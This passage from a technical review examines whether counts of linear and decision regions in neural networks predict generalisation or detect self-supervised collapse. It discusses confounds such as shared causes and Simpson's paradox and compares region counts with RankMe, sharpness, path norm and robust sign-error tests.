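The more promising use of regions is to detect collapse during training. Muthivhi and van Zyl deliberately caused a collapse by removing SimSiam's predictor, then tracked the region count and the spread of the features (each feature's standard deviation across images, averaged over all features).

The region count fell rapidly during the first 100 weight updates. By about update 150, it had dropped to 5% of its initial value, and it then stayed between 5% and 20% of that value. The spread of the features peaked at 0.02 at update 100, fluctuated until update 400, and then declined steadily. Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that collapse is visible earlier in the regions than in the features.

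The lead is about 250 updates. With 60,000 training images and mini-batches of 256, that is roughly one of the 100 epochs, so the earlier warning would save little training time.

The spread may have revealed the collapse even before it began to fall. Chen and He show that if feature vectors of length 1 point in all directions equally, each feature has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, where d is the number of features. In their working SimSiam networks, which had 2,048 features, the spread stayed near this value, 0.022. The parameter counts of Muthivhi and van Zyl's networks are consistent with a much smaller d, between 32 and 128 depending on the layer and dataset, so the spread without collapse would be between 0.09 and 0.18. If they scaled their feature vectors in the same way, a peak of 0.02 was already far too low, and comparing the spread with 1/√d would have revealed the problem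 by update 100.

The healthy self-supervised networks also lost regions early in training, so a falling region count does not by itself indicate collapse. On MNIST, their counts appear to have levelled off at 47% of the initial number for SimCLR and 62% for SimSiam and BYOL. These values are well above 5%, so a threshold might separate healthy networks from collapsing ones. Testing this would require many runs, including some with partial collapse, in which the features vary in only a few directions.

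### Feature rank as an alternative

A simpler measure can detect partial collapse without any region counting. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, estimate how many directions the features use. They collect the features of 25,600 training images in a matrix and compute its singular values σₖ, which measure how strongly the features extend in each independent direction. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the score is

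exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

A tiny constant added to each share avoids numerical problems. If three singular values are equal, the score is 3. If their shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.9. A completely collapsed encoder, which gives every image the same features, scores 1.

One would expect a link with accuracy because a linear classifier cannot add directions that the features lack. If the features use only a few directions, the classifier's scores cannot vary in more than about that many, which may be too few to distinguish all the classes. However, features that use many directions are not necessarily good, because random noise also extends in every direction.

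Garrido and colleagues tested the score on 110 networks, trained with five self-supervised methods and evaluated on 11 datasets. Within a method, networks with higher scores generally had more useful features. On average, choosing training settings by the score gave an ImageNet accuracy within half a percentage point of that from choosing them by accuracy on labelled validation images. There were exceptions, such as one method whose best network on a dataset of car models did not have the highest score.

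Garrido et al. warn against using RankMe to compare networks trained with different methods, because rank is only one of the things that affect performance. Muthivhi and van Zyl compare region counts across methods, with one network per method on each dataset. Their results therefore cannot show whether the count would help someone choose between several SimCLR networks, which is the kind of choice RankMe supports.

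Region counts might also carry much of the same information as feature rank, since Patel and Montúfar's bound links local complexity to local rank. One could test this by training many networks with a single self-supervised method under different settings, then checking whether region counts improve predictions of accuracy that already use RankMe.

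## What the studies share, where they differ, and the confounds

The table compares the main experiments on regions and boundaries. In the last column, a plus sign means networks with more regions performed better, and a minus sign means they performed worse.

| Study | Measured | Varied | Held fixed | Outcome | With more regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanin and Rolnick | Activation regions on lines | Share of random labels | Architecture | Labels memorised | Slightly more random labels (−) |
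| Novak and colleagues | Transitions near images | True or random labels | All other settings | Generalisation gap | Larger gap (−) |
| Novak and colleagues | Transitions near images | Network size and other settings | Near-perfect training accuracy | Generalisation gap | No general relation |
| Gamba and colleagues | Linear regions near images | Width | Dataset, training procedure | Test error | No consistent relation |
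| Chen and colleagues | Regions before training | Architecture | Dataset | Test accuracy | Higher accuracy (+) |
| Muthivhi and van Zyl | Linear regions on one plane | Training objective | Dataset | Representation quality | Higher quality (+) |
| Croce and colleagues | Distance to region boundaries | Region term in the loss | Architecture, decision-boundary term | Certified robustness | Less certified (−) |
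| Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk | Local complexity | Training time | Architecture, dataset | Robust accuracy | Lower, mostly because the attack failed later on (−) |
| Somepalli and colleagues | Decision regions on planes | Width | Dataset, training procedure | Test error | Higher error in all but the narrowest networks (−) |
| Li and colleagues | Decision regions on lines | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay | Architecture, dataset | Generalisation gap | Larger gap (−) |
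| Piwek and colleagues | Flat pieces of the decision boundary | Training method | Dataset | Robustness to noise | Less robust (−) |

Most of these experiments use small images and count regions only on lines, on planes or close to the data. They differ in what they count, and the counts can move in opposite directions in almost identical networks. When Gamba and colleagues widened ResNet18 beyond the peak in test error, the number of linear regions rose as test error fell. When Somepalli and colleagues did the same, the number of decision regions fell along with test error.

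The studies also differ in their results, and the two that found a positive relationship compared very different networks. Chen and colleagues included architectures that can barely learn the task, and Muthivhi and van Zyl compared networks trained with labels to networks trained without them.

### Common causes

Learning rate may affect both the number of decision regions and the generalisation gap, so the two can correlate even if neither affects the other.

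This invented example has twelve networks, four at each learning rate. The four networks in each row cover every combination of that row's two counts and two gaps.

| Learning rate | Region count | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 or 3 | 9 or 11 |
| 0.01 | 5 or 6 | 19 or 21 |
| 0.001 | 8 or 9 | 29 or 31 |

Suppose that weight decay decides which of the two counts a network has, and batch size decides which of the two gaps. At any one learning rate, the correlation between count and gap is exactly zero. Across all twelve networks, the covariance is 20 and the variances are 6.25 and 67.67, so the correlation is

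20 / √(6.25 × 67.67) = 0.97.

Partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable z, here the logarithm of the learning rate. For two quantities x and y it is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the example, r_xz is −0.980 and r_yz is −0.993. Their product is 0.973, the same as r_xy, so the partial correlation is zero. The formula removes only a straight-line effect of z. If the effect is curved, it is safer to subtract each learning rate's average from the counts and gaps and correlate what remains.

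A partial correlation near zero doesn't prove that regions have no effect, because networks with the same learning rate may differ so little in their region counts that measurement error hides any relation to generalisation. Sampling too few lines adds to that error. In one check by Li and colleagues, the average count was 2.24 with 10 lines, 2.78 with 100 and 2.79 with 500.

Their main experiment also leaves little to analyse once learning rate and batch size are fixed, because only three very weak settings of weight decay remain.

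### When pooling reverses the sign

If we keep only the networks from the invented example in which the lower count goes with the larger gap, the relation within each learning rate becomes negative. These networks are (2, 11) and (3, 9) at the highest rate, (5, 21) and (6, 19) at the middle one, and (8, 31) and (9, 29) at the lowest. The correlation is −1 at every learning rate but still 0.95 across all six networks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

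Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found real cases of trends that reverse when groups are pooled, among networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalisation. One set contained 54 networks of several depths, trained on photographs of house numbers. They fitted a power law to the eigenvalues derived from each layer's weights and averaged the exponents over the layers. A lower average exponent went with higher test accuracy among networks of equal depth, but with lower test accuracy when they pooled all the depths. A measure based on the largest eigenvalue showed the opposite reversal, with higher values going with higher accuracy at equal depth and lower accuracy in the pooled set.

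Muthivhi and van Zyl's region counts show a similar reversal, but it depends on a single network. Pooling can also weaken a real relation without reversing it. This is one reason Li and colleagues found a slightly lower correlation across three architectures than within each.

### Training stage, slices and redundant units

The relation can also depend on when training stops. In Li and colleagues' ResNet18s, the correlation between region count and generalisation gap changed from negative to strongly positive during training. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) explains how training every network for the same number of epochs can mislead. Networks that learn faster fit the training data more closely by the end, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap. Jiang and colleagues instead stopped each network when its cross-entropy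 reached about 0.01, but the small remaining differences in loss still had a rank correlation of 0.15 with the gap.

The length of a slice also changes the count. Li and colleagues extended the lines between pairs of training images in both directions and counted the decision regions again.

| Length of line | Average count | Correlation with generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| From one image to the other | 3.56 | 0.98 |
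| 3 times as long | 4.47 | 0.96 |
| 5 times as long | 5.86 | 0.92 |
| 7 times as long | 6.39 | 0.93 |

The longest lines had fewer than twice as many regions as the shortest, so the label changes less often away from the images. Line length barely affects the correlation because all networks in the same row are measured on the same kind of line. The counts are comparable only between networks measured that way.

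Redundant units can add many activation regions without changing the function. Suppose two units share a straight boundary and cancel each other's output. If that boundary crosses 100 other straight boundaries at separate points inside a window on a plane, it adds 101 activation regions. Wide networks may have a milder form of this problem, since the function seems to change very little at many of their boundaries.

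### Changing one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate useful measures from those that correlate with generalisation only through a common cause. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width, using three values for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks and tested over 40 measures.

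For each setting, they form groups of networks that differ in that setting alone. They compute Kendall's rank correlation τ between the measure and the gap in each group, and average it over the groups to get ψ. The overall score Ψ is the average of ψ over the settings:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + … + ψₙ) / n.

The twelve invented networks, which form 66 pairs, show why this helps. In the 48 pairs with different learning rates, the network with more regions always has the larger gap. The other 18 pairs add a net zero, so the ordinary τ is 48/66, or 0.73. In groups where only the learning rate changes, τ is 1. It is 0 where only weight decay changes, because the gap stays the same, and 0 where only batch size changes, because the region count stays the same. Ψ is therefore (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.33. A common cause can still produce a perfect ψ for its own setting, but Ψ is high only if the measure also tracks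 the gap when the other settings change.

Their second test uses conditional mutual information. For a pair of networks, let V_μ be +1 or −1 depending on which has the higher value of the measure, and let V_g be the same for the gap. If u stands for the known values of some settings, the conditional mutual information is

I = Σ p(u) Σ p(V_μ, V_g | u) log [p(V_μ, V_g | u) / (p(V_μ | u) p(V_g | u))].

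It measures how much the order of the two measured values reduces uncertainty about the order of the gaps, given the known settings. Dividing by the uncertainty about V_g that remains when only those settings are known puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the lowest value over every choice of up to two known settings. In the invented example, knowing the learning rate alone brings the score to zero.

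A measure with a low score can still be useful. If both orders were equally likely and the measure picked the right one with the same probability in every group, a score of 0.054 would mean it was right about 64% of the time, and a score of 0.164 about 73%.

| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0.000 |
| Bound from the layers' spectral norms | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.036 |
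| Distance from the starting weights | −0.26 | −0.34 | 0.013 |
| Inverse of the margin between scores | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.024 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.054 |
| True gap with added noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.164 |

The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, adds up the products and takes the square root. The sharpness measure reflects how small a change to the weights, relative to their size, raises the training error to 10%. This sharpness measure did best of those shown, and its Ψ was slightly higher than that of the true gap with two percentage points of noise. The spectral bound had the wrong sign for every setting, so networks with larger bounds generalised better. Its information score is still fairly high because that score ignores the direction of the relationship.

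Li and colleagues compared their region count with the same two older measures, the margin and the distance from the starting weights. Both do poorly here too, so they are easy to beat. Comparing the region count with sharpness would be a harder test.

### Looking for the worst case

An average can hide a setting for which a measure always fails. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore look at the worst case. They define an environment as two configurations that differ in one setting, such as depths of 2 and 3 with everything else equal, and train each configuration with ten random seeds. If C and C′ are the values of the measure for two such networks and G and G′ their gaps, the sign-error is

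SE = ½ E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)].

The sign-error is 0 if the measure always correctly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, 1 if it is always wrong, and 0.5 for random guessing. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error across all environments.

In the invented example, the sign-error is 0 wherever the learning rate changes. Where only batch size changes, the counts are equal and the sign-error is 0.5. Across the environments where the gap changes, the average sign-error is low, at 0.17, but the robust sign-error is 0.5, no better than chance.

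Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers. They varied learning rate, depth, width, dataset and training-set size, which gave 1,000 configurations and about 10,000 networks. Every measure had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one environment it was wrong for every pair of seeds.

A measure can fail this harsh standard and still be useful. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set. The path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth on the house-number dataset, but no measure did so across both datasets. Width was hard to test because only 328 of 4,000 environments remained after the team removed those in which the gaps differed too little to be distinguished from chance. When a region study compares a few networks without repeated seeds, we can't tell whether the differences it reports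 would survive such a filter.

Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that the conditional information test fixes at most two settings at a time, so three or more common causes acting together can still produce a positive score. Fixing all seven settings doesn't help, because every measure then scores zero.

### Later tests

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a public competition in which entrants designed measures to rank trained networks by their generalisation gap without seeing test data. The competition ranked entries only by conditional mutual information. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, later used the same 550 networks, spread over eight tasks, to test the distance from training images to the decision boundary as one such measure.

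The ordinary distance predicted test accuracy poorly. Its rank correlation averaged 0.24 over the tasks and was negative in two of them. Part of the problem may be that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images don't vary, such as the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are always black. Mouton and colleagues therefore searched only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. If P is the matrix of these directions and f_i and f_j are the scores of two classes, the distance is approximately

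(f_i − f_j) / ‖(∇f_i − ∇f_j)Pᵀ‖.

For example, if the scores differ by 2 and the difference between their gradients is (3, 4), the ordinary distance is 2/5, or 0.4. If the images vary only along the first axis, the restricted distance is 2/3, or about 0.67.

With this restriction, the average rank correlation rose to 0.66. On the competition's four held-out tasks, the measure scored 27.0 out of 100 for conditional information, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry. The measure did much worse on some tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.23 on one. In several tasks, networks of different depths followed separate trends. The gain from the restriction suggests that region counts, too, could be more informative when taken on slices along directions in which the data vary than on random slices.

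Even measures that do fairly well in these tests can be sensitive to details of training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, re-examined the path norm in ResNet-50 networks trained on increasing numbers of Fashion-MNIST images. Under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and followed no steady trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate tenfold, the norm again started at 100,000 or more and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error differed little between the three versions. In another experiment, the same tenfold reduction reversed the effect of wrong labels on the path norm.

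Zhang and Louis propose three checks for any new measure: whether it stays stable under small changes to the optimiser and learning rate, whether it reflects how difficult the data are, and whether it settles once the training error reaches zero. They also describe a way to make the weights of a normalised network grow without changing its function at any step of training. Measures based on the size of the weights then grow enormously, but region counts should stay the same, because normalisation cancels the growth and each unit still switches at the same inputs.

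### How region measures compare

None of the 24 measures that Dziugaite and colleagues tested is a region count. The closest to an untrained network's region count is the number of parameters, since region counts before training mostly reflect network size. In the tests of Jiang and colleagues, parameter count changed only with depth and width, and networks with more parameters tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. A region count taken before training would probably show much the same pattern.

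For trained networks, the paired comparisons by Novak and colleagues come close to changing one setting at a time. The number of transitions between linear regions tracked the generalisation gap in three of the four comparisons, but by the worst-case standard the one failure is enough to reject the measure. Jiang and colleagues caution that varying the share of random labels creates an artificial set of networks, so conclusions from it may not apply to ordinary training. This weakens the evidence from random-label comparisons, where region counts have tracked generalisation most consistently.

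The three checks of Zhang and Louis also distinguish between the region measures. The decision-region count of Li and colleagues hardly changes in the second half of training, while local complexity can keep falling long after a network has fitted its data. Van den Beemt and colleagues showed that this late fall depends on the optimiser. It is harder to judge whether region counts reflect the difficulty of the data. Muthivhi and van Zyl found more regions on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST for every objective, but their encoders for Fashion-MNIST were also more than twice as large.

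The 550 competition networks are publicly available, and all reached nearly the same training loss. Counting their decision regions on lines between training images would give a conditional information score directly comparable with the 27.0 for restricted distances. This test would also cover a wider range of networks than the experiment of Li and colleagues, which varied only learning rate, batch size and weight decay.
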